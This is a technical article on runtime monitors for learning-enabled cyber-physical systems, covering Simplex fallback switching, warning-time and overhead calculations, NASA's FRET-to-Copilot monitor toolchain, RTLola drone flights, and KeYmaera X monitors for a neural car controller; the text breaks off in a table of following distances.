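# Runtime monitors for safety assumptions that cannot be proved in advance in learning-enabled systems, and what they cost to run

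## What runtime monitors check and what they cost

A runtime monitor is a program that observes a running system and checks whether a stated condition holds. Software engineers have long used monitors to find faults. Monitors are also used in systems with a learning-enabled component, a part that learned its behaviour from data, such as a neural network that steers a car or detects obstacles in a camera image. Safety proofs for these systems usually depend on conditions that nobody can establish before deployment. A monitor can check some of these conditions while the system runs and trigger a safer response when one fails. The checks take processor time, and late or false alarms cause harm.

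### Why the proof is conditional

In a simple example, a car approaches a stationary obstacle at no more than 20 m/s. A neural network processes the camera image to detect obstacles, and a conventional controller brakes when the network reports one. If the brakes slow the car by at least 5 m/s², it stops within v²/2a = 400/10 = 40 m. If the network also reports every obstacle from at least 60 m away, and braking starts within half a second of the report, the car travels at most 10 m before the brakes act and 40 m afterwards, so it stops at least 10 m short of the obstacle.

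The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion holds only if the assumptions do. An assumption here is a condition on a component or its surroundings that a safety proof relies on. On a wet road, the deceleration might drop to 2.5 m/s². The stopping distance is then 80 m, and the car can hit the obstacle. Larger systems link many such steps, and the guarantee of one component serves as an assumption of the next. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, point out that a component's guarantee is meaningful only if someone has shown that its assumptions hold. They also apply this to translations between components, such as from camera output to a list of objects, where an error can pass every format check and still invalidate the reasoning that follows.

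An undischarged obligation is a condition that a proof needs but that nobody has been able to prove before deployment. The claim about the network is harder to discharge than the car's speed limit, which a few lines of limiter code can enforce. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) observe in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that existing methods for proving that a network tolerates small input changes can handle only a limited number of neurons or a limited number of altered inputs. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the latest round of an annual competition that measures progress on such proofs, and they still call neural network verification an open problem. Each task combined a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool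 scored nothing if it ran out of time or returned "unknown". A faster tool would not make the camera example provable, because nobody has a formula over pixels that singles out the images with an obstacle in them.

Unknown surroundings cause a different difficulty, which also affects statistical guarantees. Bensalem and colleagues define the failure probability of a network N as the sum, over all inputs x, of 1[N(x) ≠ f(x)] × Oₚ(x). Here f(x) is the right answer, the bracketed term is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 otherwise, and Oₚ(x) is the probability that the input x occurs in use. If the mix of inputs changes, the failure probability can change even though the network stays the same, so an estimate made on summer roads may not hold in other seasons.

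The mathematical model is also only an approximation, of the network as well as of the brakes and tyres. Many verification methods reason about exact real numbers, whereas the deployed network computes with rounded ones. Ladner and colleagues report that numerical details of the execution can determine whether an input very close to the boundary of a property counts as a violation. The organisers fixed one software version and a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ to make the answers reproducible, but concede that this gives no verdict independent of the implementation.

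### What a finite trace can settle

A trace is the sequence of observations recorded from one run of a system. Formally, a monitor is a function from finite traces to verdicts. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) use three verdicts: true, false and "?". The monitor reads one observation at a time, updates its internal state and outputs the verdict attached to that state. True and false are final because they hold however the run continues, while "?" means that the observations so far are not enough to decide between them.

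A safety property states that something bad never happens, for example that the gap to the car ahead never falls below 3 m. Every violation shows up within a finite trace and nothing later can undo it, so a single reading of 2.9 m refutes the property. A finite trace cannot confirm the property unless something else is known about the system, because the gap may still shrink later. By contrast, a finite trace can confirm a co-safety property, such as that an aircraft eventually lands, but cannot refute it.

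Some properties can be neither confirmed nor refuted from a finite trace. *Monitoring Data Minimisation* (2018) gives the example "Every request is acknowledged". After any finite trace, an open request may still be acknowledged and a later one may never be, so the verdict stays at "?" for ever. Bollig calls a property monitorable if, from every trace observed so far, some finite continuation would lead to a definite verdict. All safety and co-safety properties are monitorable, as are some properties in neither class. Engineers can often make the others monitorable by adding a deadline. "Every request is acknowledged within two seconds" is a safety property, and a monitor with a clock and a list of open requests can refute it.

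Monitorability requires only that a verdict remain possible, and the verdict may come very late. In one of Bollig's example systems, an internal error that the observer cannot see always leads to a visible signal, but the delay has no upper limit. An observer would detect every error in that system but might do so too late to prevent any harm. Monitoring can also be impractical. Zheng and colleagues note that some verified properties depend on hidden physical states, on future behaviour, or on computations too slow for the system's deadlines. The assumption that the car's network misses no obstacle is hard to monitor for this kind of reason, because a monitor that reads only the network's output has no information about what the network missed.

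### Monitor, switch and fallback

An alarm is useful only if something can act on it. The standard arrangement is the Simplex architecture, which researchers first proposed in the 1990s as a way to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update controllers while they ran. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller without any guarantee of safety, a simple and safe fallback controller, and a monitor that decides which of the two controls the system. The fallback might only brake, hover or limit the speed, and it can perform worse than the main controller because it has to be simple enough to verify. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) contrasts Simplex switching with filters that leave the main controller in place and adjust its commands gradually to satisfy the safety constraints.

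Deciding when to switch is the difficult part. Clark, Koutsoukos and colleagues (2013), in *A Study on Run Time Assurance for Complex Cyber Physical Systems*, express the rule with two sets of states. X_B contains every state from which the fallback controller can bring the system to safety without passing through an unsafe state. X_A(x, T) contains every state the system could reach from its present state x under the unverified controller within the reaction time T, which runs from recognizing that a switch is necessary to executing it. The unverified controller may stay in charge only while X_A(x, T) lies entirely inside X_B. Checking only that x is in X_B is not enough, because the state can change before the switch takes effect.

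The monitor therefore has to check a property that fails before the safety property does, when a violation is imminent but still avoidable. Clark and colleagues call this the monitoring property, and they call the safety property, such as the absence of collisions, the assurance property. In 2013 they knew of no general technique for converting one into the other. Later work has found techniques for particular classes of system, including deriving formulas from a safety proof.

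### Reacting, looking ahead and forecasting

Monitors differ in when they raise an alarm. The simplest check detects whether the property is already violated. A boundary check compares the current state, or a controller's proposed action, with a set that the designers computed beforehand. A forecasting monitor estimates during operation what is likely to happen over the next few steps or seconds, a period called its horizon.

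A boundary check evaluates an inequality on the current measurements. The designers have already worked out which states lead to trouble and placed the boundary accordingly, so the check accounts for future trouble without forecasting at run time. By the usual definitions it is still a reactive monitor, because it judges only what it has observed so far. A predictive monitor estimates, during operation, whether a violation will occur within a stated time ahead.

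In *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control*, Malik (2026) compared all of these methods on a car-following benchmark, in which the following car has to compute a new control action before the current one stops being safe. A check that fired when the gap had shrunk to the 3 m collision threshold led to a violation in every setting. So did a fixed threshold of 5.55 m, which left no time to compute the new action. Computing a new action at fixed intervals kept the car safe, but in one setting all 625 computations were unnecessary. Two other methods accounted for the computing delay and also avoided every violation. One integrated the equations of motion forward at every sample, and its median check took 121 microseconds on a small ARM processor. The other evaluated a formula prepared in advance, and its median check took 2 microseconds.

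That formula converts distance into time. If h is the remaining margin in metres and α(s) is the fastest rate at which a margin of s can shrink, the integral of 1/α(s) from 0 to h is a lower limit on the number of seconds left. For the benchmark, this limit is (√(16 + 16h) − 4)/8, so a margin of 10 m leaves at least about 1.16 s. The limit is valid only for certain combinations of speed and distance, and it is a further assumption that the controller design enforces them. The safety evidence is also thinner than the timing evidence, because the prepared formula never triggered a request for a new action in four of the six settings that Malik tabulates.

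### How much warning is enough

The car needs 40 m to stop from 20 m/s, so an alarm with 40 m left prevents a collision only if braking begins at once. Each 0.1 s of monitoring delay adds 2 m to the distance needed.

The general condition follows from adding up the delays. Call the warning time W: the interval between the moment at which the monitored condition fails and the moment at which the violation would occur if nothing changed. The failure may come just after a check, so a full checking interval Δ can pass before the monitor receives the evidence. Computing the verdict takes a further time C. The fallback controller then needs a lead R, the recovery time, which includes the handover. Prevention requires

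W > Δ + C + R.

R is how far in advance the recovery must begin, which may differ from how long the manoeuvre lasts. The car takes 4 s to stop, but it must start braking only 2 s before it would otherwise crash, because at a constant 20 m/s it would cover its 40 m stopping distance in 2 s. With a check every 0.1 s and 0.05 s of computing, the warning time has to exceed 2.15 s, which puts the alarm threshold beyond 43 m. A more accurate monitor that needed 0.5 s of computing per check would add 9 m to the threshold. On the wet road R doubles to 4 s, so the condition itself depends on assumptions, including one about the road surface.

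In Malik's example of what goes wrong without this sum, a new control action takes 20 ms to compute and verify, but the current one will remain safe for only 19 ms. A yes-or-no check passes, yet the new action will be ready 1 ms too late. That design avoids the problem by starting the computation once the guaranteed safe time falls to L + 2Δ, where L is the worst-case delay from trigger to completed handover. One Δ covers the wait for the next sample, and the other leaves time for a further check after the computation ends.

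According to *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (2023), a monitor that samples too seldom can miss a rise in risk and activate the trusted controller too late, while frequent sampling requires a faster monitor. The sampling interval also has to suit every speed and acceleration that the system may meet.

Even a timely alarm is useful only if the fallback works. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) restarted simulated robot-arm tasks from saved points in failed runs and tried different responses. In one set of 66 failed runs, 14 contained a point from which carrying on was likely enough to succeed. When the robot could also run a scripted recovery movement, the number rose to 34. In other conditions, the same script made results worse.

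### Overhead and false alarms

Overhead is the extra processing time, delay, memory or energy that monitoring adds. For processor time, Clark and colleagues use the ratio M/R, where R here is the program's own running time and M is the time the monitor adds. A program that takes 80 ms alone and 100 ms with its monitor has an overhead of 25%. Delay per check is a separate quantity. A synchronous monitor halts the system until each verdict is ready, so it can block a dangerous action but slows every step. An asynchronous monitor lets the system continue and may report a violation only after it has happened. Memory use depends on how much of the trace the monitor must keep to check the property, and energy matters most on battery-powered machines. Moving the monitor to separate hardware relieves the main processor, but a monitor attached to a data bus observes only what crosses the bus.

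Reducing the overhead of observation can produce wrong verdicts. Clark and colleagues give the example of a variable that should repeat the pattern 0, 1, 1. If the monitor samples it at fixed times and skips one value, the correct run 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 looks like 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and causes a false alarm, which is an alarm when no violation exists or follows. If the monitor reads one value twice, the faulty run 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 looks correct, which causes a missed alarm. Some designs accept a measured loss of accuracy to stay within an overhead budget.

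Published timing figures can be averages, 99th percentiles or worst cases, which have different uses. The average determines processor load and energy use. The 99th percentile is the time that 99 checks in 100 do not exceed; at ten checks a second, a check still exceeds it about once every ten seconds. The warning-time condition requires the worst case, which is the hardest to obtain. Clark and colleagues explain that tests may never exercise the slowest path through a program, and that caches and pipelines make modern processors difficult to analyse. Any bound applies only to the hardware it was derived for. Malik's 2 and 121 microseconds are medians, so they can be used to compare methods but not to show that a monitor will meet a deadline.

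False alarms cost performance, since each one hands control to a slower or more timid controller or interrupts a task that would have succeeded. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculate how many a system can afford when an alarm stops the robot and restarts the task. The break-even rate is

f* = [p/(1 − p)] × [d · c · (T_f − t_d)] / K,

where p is the share of runs that fail, d the share of failures that the monitor detects, c the cost of one time step, T_f the length of a failed run, t_d the time of the alarm, and K the cost of a needless reset and the repeated attempt. When failures are rare, p/(1 − p) is small and so is the tolerable rate. For the two capable robot policies in their main tests, even a perfect and instantaneous detector could afford false alarms on only 2.0 to 3.3% of successful runs. A real monitor tuned to 5% left one of the robots worse off than no monitor at all.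 These figures come from simulations in which every failure was a timeout, so a missed alarm wasted time and broke nothing. If a missed alarm means a crash, each detected failure saves far more and the tolerable rate rises.

### Run-time evidence in the safety argument

DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme set out to give monitors a formal place in a system's assurance case, the chain of reasoning from evidence to safety claims that engineers traditionally complete before deployment. In the programme's briefing, *Assured Autonomy*, Neema (2017) called the design-time evidence about learning-enabled systems "conditional evidence". Monitors would check the conditions during operation, and software would re-evaluate a "dynamic" assurance case as the results came in. This re-evaluation is necessary because a component that keeps learning in use can invalidate a case that reviewers have already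 accepted, as *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020), a paper from the programme, points out.

The briefing also set illustrative targets for maximum monitoring overhead of 50% in the first phase, 30% in the second and 10% in the third, while the assurance case grew from 10 items of conditional evidence to 1,000. Neema defined the final target as a share of the system's nominal resource use, so it does not limit how long any single check may take.

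## Flight software monitors generated from written requirements

The most direct source of a monitor is a written requirement. Engineers could program a check for each requirement by hand, but a mistake might go unnoticed until the check is needed. NASA researchers have built a chain of tools that generates the program from the requirement instead. The resulting monitor reads signals such as altitude and airspeed, so it works the same way whether a conventional autopilot or a neural network is flying. *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* (Dutle, Titolo and colleagues, 2020) describes how to connect the tools to ICAROUS, NASA's software for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. The paper gives the difficulty of verifying systems that use machine learning as one reason for monitoring in flight.

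### From a sentence to a formula

Engineers can enter requirements in FRET, the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, which accepts a restricted form of English called FRETish. The requirement "after a low-altitude warning, climb begins within three steps" becomes roughly "if warning the aircraft shall within 3 steps satisfy climb", where a step is one evaluation of the monitor. A FRETish sentence has up to six fields: a scope, a condition, a component, the word "shall", a timing and a response. This example has no scope, so it applies throughout the run. Adding "in flight mode" at the start would restrict it to flight.

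The grammar fixes meanings that ordinary English leaves open, sometimes in ways the engineer doesn't expect. *Automated Translation of Natural Language Requirements to Runtime Monitors*, by Perez, Mavridou and colleagues, explains that the condition takes effect at the moment it becomes true, so a warning that stays on for a minute calls for one climb, not a new one at every step. FRET has a simulator and explanatory diagrams to help engineers notice such consequences.

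FRET then translates the sentence into temporal logic, which adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". The monitor uses a past-time version, which it can evaluate from what has already happened. Adapted from the stall-avoidance example of Perez and colleagues and simplified, the formula is

H( O[=3](start ∧ ¬climb) → O[<3] climb ).

H means "at every step so far", O[=3] means "exactly three steps ago", and O[<3] means "now or at one of the last two steps". The condition "start" is true only at the step where the warning comes on. If a warning came on three steps ago when the aircraft was not yet climbing, the aircraft must have climbed at some step since. The original stall formula, which also handles entering and leaving flight mode, is several lines long, with nested brackets.

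### The stream program and its verdicts

A tool called Ogma converts the formula into Copilot, a language for writing monitors. A Copilot program consists of streams, which are sequences with one value per step. Written out by hand, the example needs four equations:

start[t] = warning[t] ∧ ¬warning[t−1]

pending[t] = start[t] ∧ ¬climb[t]

late[t] = pending[t−3] ∧ ¬(climb[t] ∨ climb[t−1] ∨ climb[t−2])

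ok[t] = ok[t−1] ∧ ¬late[t]

Before the first step, "ok" counts as true and everything else as false. In the table, 1 means true, and stored values are listed oldest first.

| Step | warning | climb | pending | Stored pending (3 values) | Stored climb (2 values) | late | ok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 0 1 | 0 0 | 0 | 1 |
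| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 1 0 | 0 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 0 0 | 0 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 0 0 | 1 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 0 1 | 0 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 1 0 | 0 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 0 0 | 0 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 | 0 | 0 |

The warning from step 1 reaches the oldest storage place at step 4, and the monitor detects that the aircraft climbed at step 3. The warning from step 5 reaches the same place at step 8. The aircraft has not climbed since that warning, so "ok" becomes false and the program calls a handler, a function that contains the response the engineers specified.

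The climb at step 9 does not restore the verdict, because H covers the whole past. Perez and colleagues saw the same effect when they attached their stall monitor to the flight simulator X-Plane. The alarm came on after the aircraft had spent ten seconds below the threshold speed, and it stayed on after the aircraft recovered.

This reactive monitor raises the alarm only when the time limit runs out, so engineers have to write the requirement to include any lead time the fallback controller needs.

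### Why memory and time stay bounded

The example stores seven true-or-false values however long the flight lasts: one for the warning, three for "pending", two for "climb" and one for "ok". In the generated C code, each stored stream occupies a ring buffer, an array of fixed length in which the newest value overwrites the oldest. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a thermostat that averages the last five temperatures. Its C program holds an array of five numbers and an index. At each step, the program computes the average, calls a heating handler if necessary, overwrites one number and advances the index, which returns to the start after the fifth place. Before generating code, Copilot rejects any program that would need future values or an unlimited history.

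The generated code also contains no loops, recursive calls or dynamic memory allocation, so one step can execute only a limited number of instructions. The handler adds its own running time.

The length of a step can also depend on how often inputs arrive. *Monitoring ROS2* (Perez, Mavridou and colleagues, 2022) extends Ogma to ROS2, a widely used software framework for robots. The generated program reruns all its monitors whenever any input arrives. If warning and climb messages each arrive ten times a second, the monitor takes 20 steps a second, and "three steps" lasts 0.15 s instead of the 0.3 s it would last at ten steps a second. The paper lists evaluation on a fixed clock as future work.

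### What the engineer gives up

A fixed buffer suits requirements with a fixed time limit and a fixed number of things to track. A rule such as "keep clear of each intruder until it has passed" may need a record for every aircraft that might appear, which a fixed buffer cannot hold. FRET has no "for every" operator over objects. In the inspection rover case study in *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025), the engineers had to use auxiliary variables in place of such operators in seven requirements.

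RTLola, a stream language, gives up part of the memory guarantee to allow such rules. It can create a new instance of a stream for each waypoint or intruder and delete it later. Baumeister, Correnson and colleagues (2025), in *An Intermediate Program Representation for Optimizing Stream-Based Languages*, explain that analysis before the run can bound the memory each instance uses. The total still depends on how many instances exist. In their tests with 10,000 input events per run, running time rose linearly with the number of intruders, so a designer with a fixed limit on running time has to limit how many intruders the monitor tracks.

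Copilot may also miss some changes in the data it monitors, because it reads shared variables at intervals instead of adding code to the monitored program. Added code could disturb that program's timing and might require a new certification. In *Challenges in High-Assurance Runtime Verification*, Goodloe says that his NASA team relied on scheduling analysis and experiments to show that sampling was fast enough, and could make no strong claim for computers without a real-time operating system. On closed hardware, some data in a specification may be impossible to observe, so engineers have to add a sensor or rewrite the specification to use data they can measure.

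### Who checks the monitor

*An Assured Open-Source Framework for Runtime Verification* (Goodloe, Scott and Perez, 2024) reports that in Copilot's early years the team flew monitors for research but never presented them to safety officials as protection against an identified hazard. That changed when NASA engineers asked for monitors to guard drones against unsafe mode changes and loss of separation from other aircraft. Such monitors count as critical flight software and need approval, so the team had to show that the generated code was correct.

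Each translation in the chain can introduce an error. In 2020, Dutle and colleagues checked the translation from FRETish to temporal logic with systematic tests over short traces, while work on a general proof continued. Scott and colleagues built CopilotVerifier for the translation from Copilot to C, and it produces a separate proof for each monitor.

The proof uses a bisimulation, a relation between the states of two systems that every step preserves. A state of the Copilot program corresponds to a state of the C program if each ring buffer holds the right values of its stream. CopilotVerifier first checks that the initial values correspond. It then assumes corresponding states at an arbitrary step, with symbols in place of actual values, runs both programs for one step, and checks that the new states correspond. It also checks that both programs call the same handlers with the same arguments.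 By induction, the two programs agree at every step, on every input. CopilotVerifier uses an SMT solver, a program that decides logical formulas automatically, for these checks. For the thermostat's step, the solver had to settle 44 conditions, 30 of which concerned array indices staying within bounds.

By default, CopilotVerifier rejects a monitor if its C code could perform an operation whose result is undefined in C, such as an integer addition that overflows. Even the test "input + 1 = 2" fails this check, because adding 1 to the largest 32-bit integer overflows. An engineer can declare that the input never reaches that value. The tool assumes this is true, so its proof holds only if it is. In its other mode, the tool proves only that the C program fails on exactly those inputs for which the Copilot operation is itself undefined, so the monitor can still crash.

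When Scott and colleagues ran the verifier on Copilot's own test examples, they found reads beyond the end of a buffer, wrong code for arrays and structures, and a sign function that returned 1 for zero in C but 0 in Copilot. They judge that random testing, which the project already used, would probably have missed some of the memory errors. The developers have fixed all of these faults. The team built the verifier in just under a year and later used it on monitors that flew on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center. Those monitors warned of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal.

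CopilotVerifier's proof depends on the C compiler, the tool's model of the compiled code and its encoding of Copilot's meaning all being correct. The tool analyses code compiled without optimisation, although engineers may switch optimisation on for the aircraft. It also assumes that the handlers do not alter the monitor's memory. By default, it checks only that both programs apply the same floating-point operations in the same order, so the proof does not cover rounding errors. It does not prove a time limit either. For the Langley flights, the evidence of bounded time and memory came from randomised tests and measurements. The proof starts from the Copilot program, so it would not catch a mistake introduced earlier by FRET or Ogma.

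### Verified monitors in Rust

*Verified Rust Monitors for Lola Specifications* (Finkbeiner, Oswald and colleagues, 2020) presents a compiler for Lola, the language from which RTLola developed. The compiler produces Rust code with annotations for an automatic proof tool. A Lola stream can refer to future values, but this delays its output. The paper's example raises an alarm when a drone's altitude is below 200 at the previous, current and next steps. The verdict for each step therefore comes one step late, and the monitor has to hold three altitudes. Memory and delay can be kept constant whenever no stream depends, directly or through other streams, on its own future values.

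Lola defines the right answer over the whole history, but the monitor discards old values, so the compiler adds a "ghost memory" that keeps every value. The proof shows that the working memory always matches the newest part of the ghost memory and that each verdict follows from it. Since information flows only into the ghost memory, the engineers can delete it after the proof without changing what the monitor does. A successful proof guarantees correct output, no memory faults and termination for inputs of any length.

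Proving the short altitude monitor took a median of 225 seconds, and a monitor for network traffic took about 15 minutes, though one run took nearly 90. The method reached its limit with a flight-phase monitor. The tool first reported a possible division by zero in the published specification. With the division removed, four runs succeeded, two were unfinished after three hours, and four crashed or ended without a clear result. For comparison, CopilotVerifier settled the one large condition for an aircraft-separation monitor in less than a second, but it treated the decimal arithmetic as a black box.

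The proofs add no overhead in flight. On a PC processor, the compiled altitude monitor averaged 6.2 nanoseconds per event, compared with 438 nanoseconds for an interpreter that reads the specification as it runs. The network monitor averaged 63.4 nanoseconds. Worst-case times for both monitors could be higher than these averages.

### What the German flights taught

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) tried these languages on ARTIS, its family of unmanned research helicopters. The first case study, *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS* (2018), used Lola and concluded that specifications with constant memory were enough for monitoring in flight. *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2020) used RTLola, which adds real-time properties. Its tool checked each specification for consistency and resource use, then translated it into a circuit for an FPGA, a configurable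 chip that runs separately from the main processor. The verified Rust compiler does not cover RTLola.

*Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account, drawn from a three-year project with the aircraft maker Volocopter. It reports that the specification hardly changed during development, but the team had to rebuild the monitor's connection to the aircraft for every stage. The monitor received spreadsheet-style files when engineers analysed old flights, simulated data in the laboratory, and a custom network protocol during test flights. The team wrote a conversion layer that handles these differences and checks at start-up that every input in the specification has a matching source. The monitor's core stays the same, so the evidence from earlier stages remains valid.

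Timing also caused trouble. One requirement gave a remote-control system 200 milliseconds to switch to its backup after losing the main connection, and a stream with a timer could check this directly. Detecting the phase of flight was harder because the sensors reported at different rates, so their latest values came from different moments. Instead, the engineers compared how often each condition had held during the last second, which makes the check more stable but slower to react. An extension called RLola addresses the separate problem of errors in the readings.

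The project also extended an earlier specification that detected when the drone crossed the boundary of its permitted area. The new version computes the distance to each side of the boundary and estimates the time until a breach.

In the final test flight, the monitor reported to the remote pilot's ground station but did not trigger any manoeuvres, which were left to later work, so the flight did not test a handover to a fallback controller. The paper gives no figures for processor time or memory. *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring* (2025) still names ARTIS and Volocopter as RTLola's major case studies, and the newer timings by Baumeister and colleagues were measured on a PC processor, not on an aircraft.

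### When the requirement is wrong

Suppose the warning in the small example comes on at step 5 and stays on, and the aircraft climbs at step 6 but descends from step 7 until it hits the ground. The warning came on once and a climb followed in time, so "ok" stays true to the end. FRET translated the sentence correctly, and CopilotVerifier could prove the C code equivalent to the stream program. But the monitor gives no protection, because the engineer wrote "begins" and forgot to require that the climb continue.

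Engineers can look for such gaps before flight. Copilot includes an interpreter for trying a specification on sample traces and can also prove general properties of the specification. For a rule on the separation of two aircraft, Goodloe and his colleagues proved, among other things, that the verdict does not depend on which aircraft is the reference point. Perez and colleagues attached generated monitors to industrial benchmark programs and fed the programs random inputs. Within seconds they found violations in cases where exhaustive model-checking tools had timed out. A violation shows that the program does not meet the requirement as written, and an expert must decide which is wrong.

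None of these methods can supply a requirement that nobody thought of. Goodloe discusses a study by the computer scientist John Rushby, which concluded that monitors should also check the assumptions that safe operation depends on. A requirements document may leave those assumptions out, but a formal safety proof must state them, so some researchers derive their monitors from the proof.

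## A neural highway car monitored by a formula taken from a safety proof

A safety proof for a moving machine must specify the permitted control actions and the machine's expected motion. ModelPlex, a method built into the theorem prover KeYmaera X, turns these specifications into formulas that a monitor can evaluate. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, applied it to a neural network that drives a car on a simulated highway. They proved a model of the traffic safe without proving anything about the network. They used the resulting formula to block unsafe actions during driving and to search for unsafe actions in advance.

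### From a proof to a formula

Prebet and colleagues introduce the method with a car on a line. The car is at position p and must keep p > 0. Its controller sets the velocity v directly, and a negative velocity moves the car towards zero. The controller runs at least once every T seconds. The model is a loop with two parts:

control: choose any v for which p + Tv > 0

physics: set t to 0, then let p′ = v and t′ = 1 for as long as t ≤ T

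The control part permits every velocity that keeps the position positive for the next T seconds. It doesn't specify a particular controller, so the same proof covers a hand-written program and a neural network. In the physics part, the position changes at rate v, and the clock t limits how long the car can move before the next decision.

The next step is to prove the invariant p > 0 (with T > 0). Suppose it holds before a decision. After t seconds the car is at p + tv, which lies between p and p + Tv because t is at most T. Both endpoints are positive, so the invariant still holds at the next decision. By induction it holds after any number of decisions, so the guarantee has no time limit.

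ModelPlex then connects the model to a real controller. It writes p, v and t for the values before the controller acts and p⁺, v⁺ and t⁺ for the values afterwards. The real action is acceptable if the control part of the model could have produced the same change. That requires some velocity v with p + Tv > 0 and v⁺ = v, an unchanged position and a reset clock. The only velocity that can satisfy v⁺ = v is v⁺ itself, so KeYmaera X can substitute it and remove the words "some velocity". The result is the monitor:

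p⁺ = p, p + Tv⁺ > 0 and t⁺ = 0.

KeYmaera X carries out this derivation as a proof, so an action that satisfies the formula is one that the safety proof already covers.

Suppose T = 0.5 s and p = 10 m. If the controller sets the velocity to −15 m/s, then p + Tv⁺ = 10 − 7.5 = 2.5, and the monitor accepts the action. If it sets the velocity to −25 m/s, the sum is 10 − 12.5 = −2.5, and the monitor rejects the action while the car is still 10 m from the limit. A monitor generated from p > 0 alone would raise no alarm until the car had reached the limit. The fallback in this example sets v to 0, which always passes because p is positive and this simplified car stops instantly.

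The monitor is reactive, and its allowance for the next T seconds comes from the proof.

### Checking the physics as well

The formula above is a controller monitor. It checks whether the controller's decision is permitted, but cannot detect when the car moves differently from the model. A model monitor checks the movement by comparing successive measurements. For the car on a line, it would require p⁺ = p + vt⁺ with t⁺ between 0 and T. After 0.4 s at −15 m/s, a car that started at 10 m should be at 4 m. If the sensor reads 3 m, either the car or the sensor is not behaving as the model assumes.

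In *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Platzer (2019) uses a bouncing ball to show why this check matters. His proof that the ball never rises above its starting height is correct, but to simplify the notation he assumes that the ball loses no speed when it bounces. The model monitor contains the equation 2g(x⁺ − x) = v² − (v⁺)², where x is the height, v is the velocity, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and ⁺ marks the later values. Suppose a real ball falls from rest at 5 m and leaves the ground at 8 m/s. With g = 10 m/s², the left side is −100 and the right side is −64, so the monitor raises an alarm. The alarm means only that the proof does not apply to this ball, which is still safe.

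Real measurements would also almost never satisfy an exact equation, because sensors and motors are never exact. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (*VeriPhy*, 2018) point out that a safety proof often needs much less than the exact path. For a small robot approaching a wall, their model monitor tests only whether the measured motion is consistent with the robot's maximum speed.

The controller monitor rejects a bad command before it reaches the motors, so the fallback can replace it. The model monitor detects a physical effect only after it has happened. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) proves that replacing a bad command preserves the invariant, provided the physics behaves as modelled. If the physics departs from the model, the theorem covers only a fallback that starts when the departure begins. A real fallback can start only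 after a measurement reveals the departure, so braking is still sensible but does not have the same guarantee.

### Variables that nobody can measure

Both formulas compare values before and after a step, but some of these values may be unavailable. For example, a car can record the acceleration it commanded, but wheel slip makes the true acceleration different. Mitsch and Platzer's monitor instead checks whether some value within the assumed limits would explain the measurements. Before deployment, KeYmaera X and an external solver convert this check into ordinary arithmetic, so the monitor does not have to search for the value at runtime.

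Sensor errors need the same treatment. The monitor accepts a pair of readings if they are consistent with at least one possible true value. The controller cannot determine which value is correct, so it must also choose an action that is safe for every possible true value. The guarantee depends on both conditions and on the sensor staying within its stated error.

A monitor that compares only neighbouring readings can miss a slow drift. Suppose another aircraft flies at a constant speed and the sensor is accurate to within 0.1, so two readings can differ by at most 0.2. The readings 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80 pass, because neighbouring readings differ by only 0.15. Yet no constant speed fits all three, because the first reading puts the true speed between 0.40 and 0.60 and the third puts it between 0.70 and 0.90. Mitsch and Platzer's improved monitor catches this without storing the whole trace.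 It keeps only the lowest and highest speeds that fit every reading so far. After the second reading these are 0.55 and 0.60, and the third reading causes an alarm.

In their simulations, the monitors classified every step correctly when the sensors were perfect. With random sensor errors in a model of a water tank, the monitor should have raised an alarm on 6% of the steps it accepted, and it raised false alarms on 7% of the harmless steps.

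### The highway formula

The highway model has two cars in a single lane. The car in front may change its acceleration at any moment within its physical limits. A neural network controls the car behind, updating its action at least once every T seconds, and this car's brakes may be weaker than those of the car in front. The network has three outputs, for braking, holding speed and accelerating, and the largest output determines the action.

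The proof rests on a comparison of stopping positions. Let d be the distance between the same point on each car, L the length of a car, vₑ the speed of the neural car and vₒ the speed of the car in front. Let b be the weakest braking that the neural car can rely on and B the hardest braking of the car in front, both as positive numbers. If both cars brake now, they stay apart as long as

d + vₒ²/2B > L + vₑ²/2b.

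This inequality is the core of the invariant. The monitor permits actions other than braking only if the neural car could still brake safely up to T seconds later. Holding speed therefore adds Tvₑ to the right side. Accelerating at a rate A adds (1 + A/b)(Tvₑ + AT²/2), which covers the distance travelled before the next decision and the extra distance needed to stop from a higher speed.

The following distances use round numbers chosen for illustration: both cars travel at 20 m/s, L = 5 m, T = 1 s, b = 4 m/s², and B and A are both 5 m/s².

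| Action | Added distance | Smallest safe d |
|---|---|---|
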